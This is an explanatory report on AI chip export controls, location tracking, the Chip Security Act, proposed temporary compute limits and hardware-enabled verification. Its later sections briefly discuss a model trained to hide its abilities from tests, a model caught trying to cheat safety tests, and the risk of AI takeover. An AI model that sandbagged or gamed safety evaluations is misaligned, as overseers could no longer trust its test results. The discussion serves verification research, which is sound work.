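Estimates of the scale of chip smuggling into China are rough. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for stricter controls, estimates that 140,000 chips worth $5–7 billion were diverted there in 2024. A Financial Times investigation cited by Transformer found that $1 billion worth had entered China in three months. Criminal cases have grown. By late 2025, US prosecutors had charged smuggling rings over more than $160 million of Nvidia processors, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT World. In March 2026, they accused three people of conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth, according to the Indian news site Asianet Newsable.

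Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any chip diversion. In October 2026 Nvidia still called the known cases insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already had, according to the Argentine news site Infobae. By December Huang had changed his position, telling senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

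The case that prompted the hearing concerns Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. Nvidia says it stopped all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), which relays reporting by Bloomberg and Semafor, describes Malaysian trade records of Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, worth about $787 million, in November 2025. Bloomberg also reported that Nvidia's sales disclosures to the US government left out about 50,000 chips. Nvidia says it has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled anything, Megaspeed says it obeys export law, and the Justice Department is still investigating. If Bloomberg is right, officials did not have a correct count of the chips sold, which is the first thing any tracking system needs.

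### Fleet Intelligence

Fleet Intelligence is software that data centre operators install on their own servers. Nvidia markets it mainly as a way to monitor the condition of thousands of chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. It collects telemetry (measurements that chips make of their own operation) and reports on the chips' health, integrity and inventory. It can also use the chips' confidential-computing features to estimate their location from the delay in messages to and from Nvidia's servers.

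The tool was initially optional. In December 2025, TRT World reported that Nvidia would offer it first for Blackwell chips and was looking for ways to support two older generations, including the one the H100 belongs to. Nvidia confirmed then that the software could show which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

On 30 November 2026, three days before the Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The requirement applies to "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the tool will confirm the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Commerce Department, and Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia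 says the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips.

Even if each of the 100,000 chips were worth three H100s, the tool would cover only 1.5% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted by the end of 2025. But five large American companies own most of the world's AI compute and are unlikely to smuggle it, so a better measure would be the share of chips covered in the countries that smugglers use.

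A more serious weakness is that smugglers can leave off the software that reports a chip's location to Nvidia. Tracking can still help by revealing which chips aren't reporting. If a provider bought 5,000 chips and only 3,000 report, Nvidia knows to ask about the other 2,000. Someone then has to act on the answer, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalties. The requirement also applies only to cloud providers, and the shell companies Grunewald describes don't need to provide any cloud service.

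Nvidia would also have a conflict of interest as an inspector, since it profits from the sales it would be checking. In January 2026, according to a Semafor report relayed by Freedom Bunker, officials working on licences to export H200 chips to China wanted sellers to find out who their cloud customers were before shipping. Nvidia's general counsel called this a deal-killer. The company also wanted the threshold for checking a buyer raised from orders of a few thousand chips to orders of tens of thousands.

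### The Chip Security Act

Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill gave the government 180 days to require location verification, with a study of features such as tamper protection or throttling to follow. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version on 26 March 2026. In June, Representative Bill Huizenga, one of the sponsors, offered the text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga 2026) gives the Commerce Department 210 days to study possible mechanisms and report to Congress, 270 days to propose regulations, and one year to make them final.

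After that, every AI chip for data centres that a company exports, or moves within or between foreign countries, would need a "chip security mechanism", a reliable way to check whether someone has diverted it to a country such as China. The June text accepts several:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company that keeps them under secure control or from another organisation the department considers reliable (here a company signs, not a chip);
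- location checks by signal delay, using a trusted server and secure software or firmware;
- any other method, or combination of methods, that the department thinks gives significant confidence.

The department could choose different methods for different regions and buyers. For example, an American cloud company might sign statements about its data centre in Malaysia, while a local competitor let auditors in. The law, which newspapers usually describe as a tracking mandate, could therefore work without any feature built into the chips.

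The rules for missing chips may matter more than the choice of method. Under the June text, if a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden countries, and a reasonable time for repairs has passed, the department could require the company to report the failure. The department could also keep a record of the location and current user of each covered chip abroad. This record would resemble the chip registry that researchers have proposed for international agreements, except that a single government would run it.

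The bill would not direct the department to require kill switches, geofencing (which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area) or location features that need physical changes to hardware. It exempts chips inside the United States. The department could also waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness.

The act would therefore help officials locate a smuggled chip, prosecute the seller and stop further deliveries, but the chip would keep working for its new owner. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* describes an earlier plan by Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, to stop chips from starting up without a valid licence. Infobae reports that he will propose a similar law in 2027, under which each advanced processor would have to check its licence before connecting. Ansari classes this kind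 of on-chip enforcement as still in research.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out a flaw in the March version's audit option. "Periodic" inspections need not be random, so an operator who knows the date can remove the evidence beforehand. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is a good one, and the word "periodic" remains in the June text. The department could fix this in its regulations by requiring audits at short notice.

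As of 4 December 2026 the act was not yet law but was close. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that Tim Scott, the Banking Committee's chairman, gave the last approval needed to attach it to the final defence bill shortly before opening the 3 December hearing. Her unnamed sources said the act had changed little, but congressional leaders had not released the final text. Both chambers still had to vote, though they have passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The hearings may also lead to scrutiny of the government's own enforcement, since the committee authorised a subpoena for the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

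The same package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking machines. The Chip Security Act would provide a way to check compliance with one of these rules. Export rules have changed more often than the technology. President Trump decided in December 2025 to allow H200 exports to China, and within a year Nvidia had stopped selling them there. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment argued in a 2025 interview with Transformer that location checks make sense only while the US government wants to restrict China's access to chips.

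Lawmakers also worry about remote rental, which a location check cannot detect. In his opening statement, Scott mentioned reports of Chinese developers using American chips over the internet from Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The House passed a Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give the Commerce Department power over such rentals, but it stalled in the Senate. The AI Overwatch Act now contains provisions on remote access. On 17 November the Commerce Department also said it would restrict shipments of advanced chips to Southeast Asia, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Officials might not need such a blunt, region-wide measure if they could tell who was using each chip.

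### Feasibility, security and cost

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia had made a similar case to congressional staff in 2025. Former staff members told Semafor the company had said that tracking would require entirely new technology and would still be easy to fool.

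Foster's account differs. He told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster is promoting the bill, so he is not neutral, but Nvidia's own conduct supports him. The company was demonstrating location software privately by December 2025, and a year later it made the software compulsory for some customers. It is hard to believe that the software required entirely new technology.

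The complaint that the method is untested is fairer. The published experiments with signal delay involved few machines, and they are weak evidence of how well it would work on hundreds of thousands of chips, some of whose owners want to falsify the results. Even a system that wrongly flagged only 1% of compliant chips would raise 1,000 false alarms for every 100,000 it checked, and officials would have to investigate them.

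Critics also worry about security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* warns that location features could make the chips, and the systems that depend on them, easier to attack. Nvidia's chief security officer wrote in August 2025 that building backdoors and kill switches into chips "would be a gift to hackers". This argument is strong against a kill switch, which an intruder could use to shut down a data centre, but weaker against a location check, because the chip only responds to a query and accepts no command to stop. Additional software always brings some risk, and the June text directs the department to prioritise reducing such risks in any later, stronger requirements.

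Nvidia's commercial objection is that foreign customers may buy from Huawei instead because they distrust chips that report to the US government. Transformer judged Chinese chips to be far behind in quality and scale in September 2025, which limits the threat for now. The June text includes a waiver that could be used if that changes.

Cost is probably the weakest objection. In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found that signal-based checks were the cheapest of the act's options, according to Infobae, citing MIT Technology Review. MIT Technology Review also considers them the hardest to evade. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that a software system would cost less than $1 million over several years. Transformer cites a larger estimate from the same institute,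 of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. Even the top figure is less than 2% of the value of the GB300 processors that Megaspeed reportedly imported in one month.

The government's costs would also be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the export-control bureau would need ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. It also puts the private cost of the bill's mandates below $214 million a year, but this covers only requests for information from companies that need no export licence. Federal accounting does not treat licence conditions as mandates, so the estimate leaves out what Nvidia would spend on tracking its exports. Ten employees who also write regulations and process licences could not audit many data centres in person, so the bureau would probably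 have to rely on signals from the chips and on companies' own statements.

### Why exports are the easier case

The United States can impose tracking on its chip exports without anyone else's agreement because Nvidia is an American company, and the government can block sales to buyers who refuse the tracking software. Two rival countries would not have this leverage over each other. China has its own chip designers and has already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, so it would be unlikely to accept location reports from servers that Nvidia runs.

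Export control also requires simpler information, namely whether a chip is in a forbidden country. Verifying an agreement to limit training would require knowing what the chips were computing, which neither Fleet Intelligence nor the Chip Security Act would establish.

Export controls can also tolerate more failure than a limit on training runs can. If tracking stopped nine-tenths of smuggling, the US government could reasonably call it a success, because the aim is to slow a competitor down. Under a limit on training runs, the same leak could defeat the limit. If the estimate of 140,000 diverted chips is right and all of them were H100s, a single cluster of them at full speed would perform about 2.8 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations per second and complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in just over four days. If tracking had stopped nine-tenths of those chips, the remaining 14,000 would still need only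 about six weeks.

American tracking could still provide things an agreement would need, including landmark servers, a record of exported chips and experience with false alarms. But it would monitor only American exports, and China would want to know at least as much about the chips inside the United States, which the act exempts.

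## The case for a temporary limit on computing power

A temporary compute limit would slow down everyone who signed up to it, including the country in the lead, whereas export controls slow down a rival. Its supporters argue that even the leader would benefit, because developers may be able to build a dangerously capable AI system before they have learned how to make one safe. Safety research takes time, and limiting compute is probably the easiest way to get more time for it.

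### Building the brakes

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, set out this argument in a 2026 essay. He pictures AI development as a series of stages. At each one, developers have to learn enough about safety to build the next generation of systems without losing control of them. If they run out of time even once, the result could be human extinction. Human researchers are few and slow, so Carlsmith hopes AI systems will do much of the safety research, but those systems would need time too.

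Carlsmith wants governments and companies to be able to slow AI development if stronger evidence shows that they must, which he calls "building the brakes". He does not call for an immediate halt, and a government could support building the brakes while hoping never to use them. He argues that anyone who refuses must either claim that there is no realistic case in which unrestrained AI development kills or disempowers humanity, or accept that in such a case the plan is to die. This leaves out people who think the brakes would fail or do more harm than good, but he spends much of the essay on their objections.

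A country racing to build AI can have good reason to slow down if its rival does too. Carlsmith gives an invented example in which two countries could each build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at all mental tasks. The chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. When your rival is racing, you reduce the danger by racing too. But when your rival is going slowly, racing raises the chance of extinction from 10% to 50%, and a government could easily decide that winning isn't worth that risk.

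Each country's best choice is then to match the other, so reliable ways of checking on each other might be enough to keep both slow. But the example assumes that both governments believe the figures. Carlsmith accepts that a government that thought the danger imaginary would race anyway.

### What a delay costs

If safe superintelligence would save lives, delaying it means more people die. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Carlsmith adds a 0.1% yearly chance that some other catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, permanently ruins humanity's future. Even if safe superintelligence would end both risks, he estimates that a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The lower figure applies if you care mainly about future generations, and the higher one if you care mainly about people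 alive now.

He thinks the first few years of a delay would easily achieve this, because researchers would make the easiest discoveries first. He is much less sure about a delay lasting decades. The same reasoning also counts against requiring near-certainty before lifting a limit. Once another year of research would lower the risk by only, say, 0.05 points, waiting longer would do more harm than good, even if the remaining risk was uncomfortably high.

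Carlsmith worries most about who might gain power under a limit. An authority strong enough to stop the United States and China from building advanced AI could abuse its power, particularly if it also ran the only permitted AI project. A limit might also let authoritarian countries catch up with democratic ones. He thinks these dangers could make some limits a mistake even if AI still posed a significant risk.

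### Calls and pauses in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The following week, AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, quoted the letter's main request in *How to pace the US frontier*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted these tools, which are brakes in Carlsmith's sense, to be developed, but were not yet asking anyone to use them.

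An earlier statement, signed in late 2025 by tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and members of the public, went further and called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out a detailed plan for such a ban. MIRI is an American research organisation that considers extinction the likely result of building superintelligence with present methods.

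OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their own work in 2026. Such a pause needs no treaty or special hardware, but it does not bind other developers. Carlsmith points out that a leading company can slow down only while its lead lasts, after which it falls behind and others create the same danger. Even a pause by every American company would be short. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese developer might catch up in around six months. The AI Futures Project estimates about a year, because Chinese companies learn much from American models and would have no new ones to copy during a pause.

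### Limits that one country could impose

The AI Futures Project proposed several ways for the US government to slow its own companies down, but calls them tentative because it worked on them for less than a week. The simplest is a short pause, during which companies would have to use all their compute for inference for outside customers. They would keep earning money from existing models but could not train new ones. The group sees a pause as a stopgap because companies could still prepare for the end of it, for example by generating training data beforehand, and their engineers would keep finding cheaper ways to run models.

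A more lasting design would let some research continue. Companies would have to spend at least 70% of their compute on outside inference and at least 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors would find it hard to tell safety research from other research, since most projects involve both. The group would therefore make companies publish the code and results of all work on the safety share, with limited exceptions. A company that used this share to improve its products would pay the whole cost and hand the benefits to its competitors. But companies might also avoid experimenting on their best models for fear of revealing how those models work. For this reason, the group would begin with a safety share of about 5% and raise it once the rules worked.

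Five per cent of a large company's computing power is still a lot. Five per cent of the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025, running at 40% of full speed, could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about five weeks. If OpenAI doubled its fleet, its research compute would also double at the same percentages.

A cap on research compute would prevent this by setting an absolute limit on the number of operations a company could spend on research each month. A government could tax research below the cap to give companies a reason to stay well under it. It could also limit individual training runs, in case a company disguised research as something else. The cap would need frequent revision as algorithms improved.

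Under another of the group's proposals, companies could use an AI model in their research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This would have little effect while AI contributed little to research, but a large effect if AI began to speed it up dramatically. By contrast, according to the AI Futures Project's modelling, fixed compute shares add most of the extra time while systems are still relatively weak, when it is less valuable.

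The group's ideal would be a limit on risk itself. Independent assessors would estimate how likely each company was to cause an irreversible AI takeover, and the government might allow each company no more than 1% a month. Even then, three companies at that limit would together create a risk of about 30% in a year. The group compares this with the US standard for catastrophic aircraft failures, which is one in a billion per flight hour. The estimates would also depend on judgement, so companies could pressure the assessors, and a hostile government could use the estimates against a company it disliked. A rule about percentages of compute leaves much less room for either.

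The group disagrees about when limits should begin. Some members favour aggressive limits now, and others think limits today would be neutral or only slightly good. They all want limits in place by the time companies would rather dismiss every human software engineer than give up AI. Their median estimates for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030.

### MIRI's long halt

MIRI's draft agreement could last for decades. The United States and China would lead it, and other countries would join later. Its main limits are:

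| What the rule covers | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| Training runs above 10²² FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
| Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Declaration and monitoring, in an approved facility |

Post-training normally means further training of a finished model. In the draft it also covers any new training of a model that existed before the agreement. The draft sets a separate limit on post-training because developers have already published many powerful models, which nobody can recall. Scher and colleagues think governments can at least stop people from improving these models substantially.

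These limits are very low. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a figure below the frontier because nobody can predict how capable a model will be before training it, and because they wanted some protection against better algorithms. They describe all the numbers as guesses that negotiators should revise.

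A developer planning a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to report its code, data and expected total computation in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. They would check that it used only methods from an approved list, and a joint technical body could stop it if the model began to show worrying abilities. That body could also exempt safe projects, such as medical software or self-driving cars.

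Each country would have to find all its clusters above 16 H100-equivalents and bring them under monitoring within 120 days of the agreement taking effect. Large data centres could stay where they were and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored building and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals.

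### Why sixteen chips

The limit on clusters makes the limit on training much easier to check. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, and training rarely keeps chips fully busy. At 40% use, 16 of them perform

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

A cluster of 16 chips takes about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴. Anyone with such a cluster could therefore do a small run without supervision, but a banned run would take too long to be practical. Inspectors don't need to know what clusters this small are doing, as long as they can find all the larger ones.

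Scher and colleagues assume, less reassuringly, that the chips use faster 8-bit arithmetic and run at half their peak speed. The chips then need only 7.3 days in one case and two years in the other. A patient government might accept even the two-year wait.

The post-training limit fits the cluster limit less well. Sixteen chips would reach 10²³ FLOP in about six months on the first set of assumptions and in 73 days on the second, so someone could break the post-training limit without owning a cluster large enough to declare. Scher and colleagues accept that the cluster limit may have to fall, perhaps to eight chips.

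Hidden clusters are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to find data centres with 100,000 chips easily, and those with 10,000 probably without much trouble. They are unsure about 1,000 chips, and think that clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s would complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month, and 100 would need nine or ten months. So inspectors might miss some clusters that could break the main rule in a reasonable time.

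### When the same result takes less compute

The main objection to any compute threshold is that developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less compute. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that even a compute limit below the level now in common use would not fully pause AI, because better data and algorithms would continue to improve the models.

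Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. After *t* years, a developer could match a model that originally took 10²⁴ FLOP with

10²⁴ ÷ 3ᵗ FLOP.

| Years after the limit begins | FLOP needed for the same capability | Time on 16 H100s at 40% use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 20 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 7 months |
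| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 67 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 22 days |

After three years, a run that once took 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 4 × 10²². This moves it from the banned range into the range where inspectors may approve it. A small undeclared cluster could finish the run in just over two months, and a hidden cluster of 100 chips would need less than 11 days.

The rate is uncertain. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the requirement halves every eight months, close to a threefold fall each year, with a range of 5 to 14 months. After three years, the run would still take 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP at the slowest rate, but only about 7 × 10²¹ at the fastest, which is below the level at which the draft requires any monitoring.

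The draft allows the technical body to lower the thresholds, subject to a veto by either the United States or China. But cutting them to a third each year would soon become impractical. To give the same protection after three years, the cluster limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to about 0.6 of an H100, the equivalent of no more than a handful of ordinary personal computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

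Progress could also come in jumps, and governments might get little warning of them. By one estimate, the transformer architecture behind today's language models cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress.

### Restricting research as well

The draft therefore also restricts research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to train it across scattered small clusters, and the design and manufacture of more efficient AI chips. Research on specific uses, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted. Each government would have to punish violations at home, and a technical body would decide which restricted work could continue under supervision and which had to stop.

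If the restrictions worked, the requirement would fall more slowly than in the table. Scher and colleagues would check compliance by interviewing researchers, following where former AI researchers work, protecting whistleblowers and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. They think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier. Inspectors at permitted training runs would also look for unfamiliar methods, which would suggest secret research.

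*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that experts are rare and that researchers need compute to test their ideas, both of which should make research easier to restrict. A limit on chips would therefore slow research even without a separate ban. The paper also predicts that AI will automate much of the research. That would make restrictions much harder to verify, because interviews and employment records would reveal little about work done by software.

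Carlsmith considers research on algorithms one of the greatest difficulties for an international limit. The United States might be confident that China was not building a data centre, but much less sure that no small team there was improving algorithms in secret. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after joining the treaty that banned it. Carlsmith thinks surveillance thorough enough to rule out secret AI research would itself be frightening. If nothing slowed algorithmic progress, a cheat with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and a cheat with a hundredth would take about four and a half.

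Carlsmith nevertheless concludes that a large group of countries could probably prevent dangerous systems for at least a few years, even if algorithms kept improving, but he doubts they could do so for decades. This fits the figures above, which show a fixed threshold losing most of its effect in three or four years. Compute limits therefore look useful for a short slowdown. A halt as long as MIRI wants would depend much more on controlling research, which is harder to check and more intrusive.

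A temporary limit would also have to start early enough. Limits on training do little about a dangerous model that already exists, since running it requires no further training. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments would then have to monitor inference and supervise even small clusters capable of running such a model. Scher and colleagues thought in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough to require this. Their judgement is more than a year old, and the AI Futures Project's estimates suggest it may not hold much longer.

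### When the limit ends

A limit could make progress more sudden after it ended, because factories might continue to make chips and researchers might continue to improve algorithms in the meantime. Developers could then start using the additional chips and better algorithms all at once.

If compute kept doubling every ten months, as Epoch AI found for Nvidia's chips, it would grow about 12-fold in three years, while algorithms improving threefold a year would make each operation 27 times as useful. Together, these gains would be equivalent to about 320 times as much compute. Without a limit, developers would have made the same gains gradually, and governments and safety researchers could have responded to each new generation of models. After a three-year limit, the increase might arrive within months. (This is a pessimistic case. Companies would probably buy fewer chips if they could not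 use them for training, and restrictions on research would slow down the algorithms.)

The AI Futures Project thinks this danger is greater with an international limit than with a domestic one, because an international limit could last longer and leave more unused compute. Plan A, its proposal for an international agreement, includes a way for countries to destroy each other's compute if the agreement collapses. MIRI's draft would let the United States and China jointly limit how many AI chips the world makes each year.

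An agreement could also collapse early because the stock of chips keeps growing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that have paused frontier AI. As compute grows, a country that secretly resumed work would reach the old frontier sooner, leaving the other less time to detect the breach and respond. In Gan's example, cooperation remains worthwhile for both countries until month 18.9. If both also did the same amount of verified safety research, it would last until month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to month 31.8. The exact months depend on the assumptions, but the example gives a good reason to invest in cheap verification before a pause begins.

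Finke warns that if a limit has an announced end date, developers would use the last months to prepare for a burst of training. He recommends a fixed initial period, with a new organisation set up at its start. After that period, the organisation would specify the conditions for developing AI safely, and the parties would raise the limit in steps as these were met. If they began at 10²⁴ FLOP, for example, they could move to 10²⁵ and study the resulting models before considering 10²⁶. Carlsmith also prefers a permanent system of checks at each stage to a single pause followed by a race.

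Approving each step would be difficult between rival countries. To show that its next model was safe, an American company might have to tell an international body how it built the model, and the body's Chinese staff could pass the methods on. Within one country, companies can show such secrets to a regulator that has no AI project of its own. Carlsmith sees no equally neutral body between the United States and China, and thinks this could be a serious obstacle to cooperation.

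A country might also leave early. Finke recommends four months' notice, because that is the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, and a longer wait might let a country outside the agreement catch up with its members. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, according to its *Summary*, during which the other members could make sure that the departing country did not keep the means to build superintelligence. Governments would find Finke's period easier to accept, since they could leave quickly if circumstances changed, but MIRI's offers better protection against a surge, provided that the departing country cooperates for the whole year.

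### Which limits need new hardware

Enforcing a limit on the number of chips requires only a reliable count. This applies to a ceiling on chip production, an order to switch chips off, and MIRI's proposed ban on unmonitored clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. Officials would need factory records, customs data, inspections and perhaps electricity readings, but nothing new inside the chips. The count would still be wrong if someone hid a stock of chips.

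A limit on how people use chips, such as a cap on research compute or the AI Futures Project's shares of 70% and 25%, requires more, because checking it means knowing what each part of a data centre is doing. The AI Futures Project thinks that within one country, auditors with employee-level access would be enough, backed by whistleblowers and heavy penalties. It believes the US government could impose some form of limit almost immediately. The rule about nine-month-old models would also rely on auditors, who would have to judge whether a model was helping with AI research.

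The group wants stronger hardware for use between rival states, such as taps on the network connections between chips. Scher and colleagues would begin with human inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips, along with sealed cameras and power measurements, and would add mechanisms on the chips later. They estimate that secure versions of these mechanisms would take another two to five years to develop, and one or two more to fit to existing chips if governments had already located the chips.

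A device that could reliably distinguish inference from training would make a limit less disruptive, because companies could keep serving customers with fewer inspections. Without such a device, the limit has to be broader. MIRI's draft would require owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify. The AI Futures Project expects that if the United States and China agreed to a pause without preparing for it, each might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a time.

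## The case for hardware as a lasting basis for agreements

A fixed limit on training compute loses most of its effect within a few years, and nobody knows which rule would suit later AI systems. In their flexHEG proposal, Onni Aarne, James Petrie, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple therefore propose preparing hardware that can support many rules and update them as the risks change. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the risks it discusses as speculative to various degrees, but argues that states with the devices already in place could respond to whichever risks proved real without negotiating a new treaty for each.

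The proposal addresses what *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) calls the assurance dilemma. Two rivals may both prefer an agreement and still fail to make one because neither can be sure the other would keep it. When an interviewer asked US Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable, he said he did not know, partly because China might continue.

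Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse doubt that the inspection methods used for nuclear weapons would be enough to verify an AI agreement. Inspectors can tell whether a country is making reactor fuel or a bomb by how far it has enriched its uranium. They can also estimate how long a bomb would take and schedule their visits accordingly. But computations leave no physical trace in a chip, and nobody can predict AI progress well enough to know how often inspectors should come. If it worked, a processor that monitored the chip continuously would avoid both problems.

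Better algorithms would also weaken any fixed threshold the device enforced. But in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion to their engineering study, Aarne and Petrie argue that an agreement only has to keep up with the most advanced models. A better algorithm also helps whoever has the most compute, so the most capable models should still come from the largest clusters. The owners of those clusters could then use their models to defend against weaker ones. This is plausible for cyberattacks, since defenders can use AI to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. It is less convincing for an engineered pathogen, because vaccinating everyone would take time even with help from a very capable model.

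The proposal has become more modest. An early memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), claimed that checks inside the chip would remove the need for chip registries, location checks and human inspections. By April 2025, Petrie and colleagues had decided that nobody could justify so much trust in a new technology. They now expect early devices to need occasional inspections, and therefore a register of who owns them. This makes the proposal more believable, but also dependent on much of the bureaucracy that the hardware was meant to replace.

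### What companies could prove to each other

Companies could use these devices before any treaty existed. At present, a developer that says it has tested a model thoroughly can offer outsiders either its word or access to the model, which is probably its most valuable secret. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, an essay from a Washington think tank, compares this to the used-car market before odometers, when buyers hesitated because they could not tell how far a car had travelled. (Dishonest sellers later learned to wind odometers back, and a guarantee processor would need protection against the same trick.)

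The basic tool is a signed record, or receipt, that accompanies each piece of data and describes how the chips produced it. Suppose three groups of chips contribute 2, 3 and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to a model. Their guarantee processors combine the receipts into a total of 9 × 10²⁵, then sign a statement that the model took less than 10²⁶. Outsiders see only that statement, so the exact figure stays private.

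Receipts can also include a hash of the training data, so a developer can later prove to an auditor which data it used. Proving that a dangerous dataset was absent is harder. One crude solution is to train only on collections that auditors have examined.

A company might also want to show that it has not trained any model above a certain size. It would produce receipts for everything its chips did, including idle time, and show that the total matches what the chips could have done. If a data centre can perform 3 × 10²⁶ operations in a month and the receipts cover 2.9 × 10²⁶, the missing 10²⁵ is too small to hide a run of 10²⁶. But if the same amount went missing every month, the total would reach 1.2 × 10²⁶ after a year, which is enough to hide such a run. The company would therefore have to keep the total gap small for as long as the promise lasted.

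As a partial remedy for chips that lack the device, Aarne and Petrie suggest checking that every model on the market matches a declared training run. They think companies would be reluctant to spend enormous sums on a model they could never release. This is less reassuring if the most valuable use of a model is to speed up the company's own research, because the company would then not need to release it.

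Outsiders will often care more about how a finished model behaves than about how much computing went into it. The device could test the model while keeping the model and the test questions secret, as the pilot with Anthropic did on existing chips. If the developer knew the questions, it could train the model to pass them. If trusted devices were scarce, Aarne and Petrie would reserve them for these tests, which need far fewer chips than training does. The main weakness is that a developer could train its model to hide its abilities from tests in general. Petrie and colleagues call preventing this a very difficult open problem.

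Verified records could also make warnings more credible. Suppose a developer catches its model making a sophisticated attempt to cheat in safety tests. The developer might want to warn its rivals so that they are more careful too, but they could suspect a trick to slow them down. A signed record of the test would give them a reason to believe the warning.

Software could in theory provide some of this evidence without new hardware. A zero-knowledge proof cryptographically proves that a statement is true without revealing anything else, but Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse say it still requires too much computation for all but narrow uses in AI. Petrie, in *Guaranteeable Memory*, proposes a different piece of hardware, a small open-source chip beneath the AI chip's memory. It would observe the data going in and out, and could recheck random parts of the work the owner claimed to have done.

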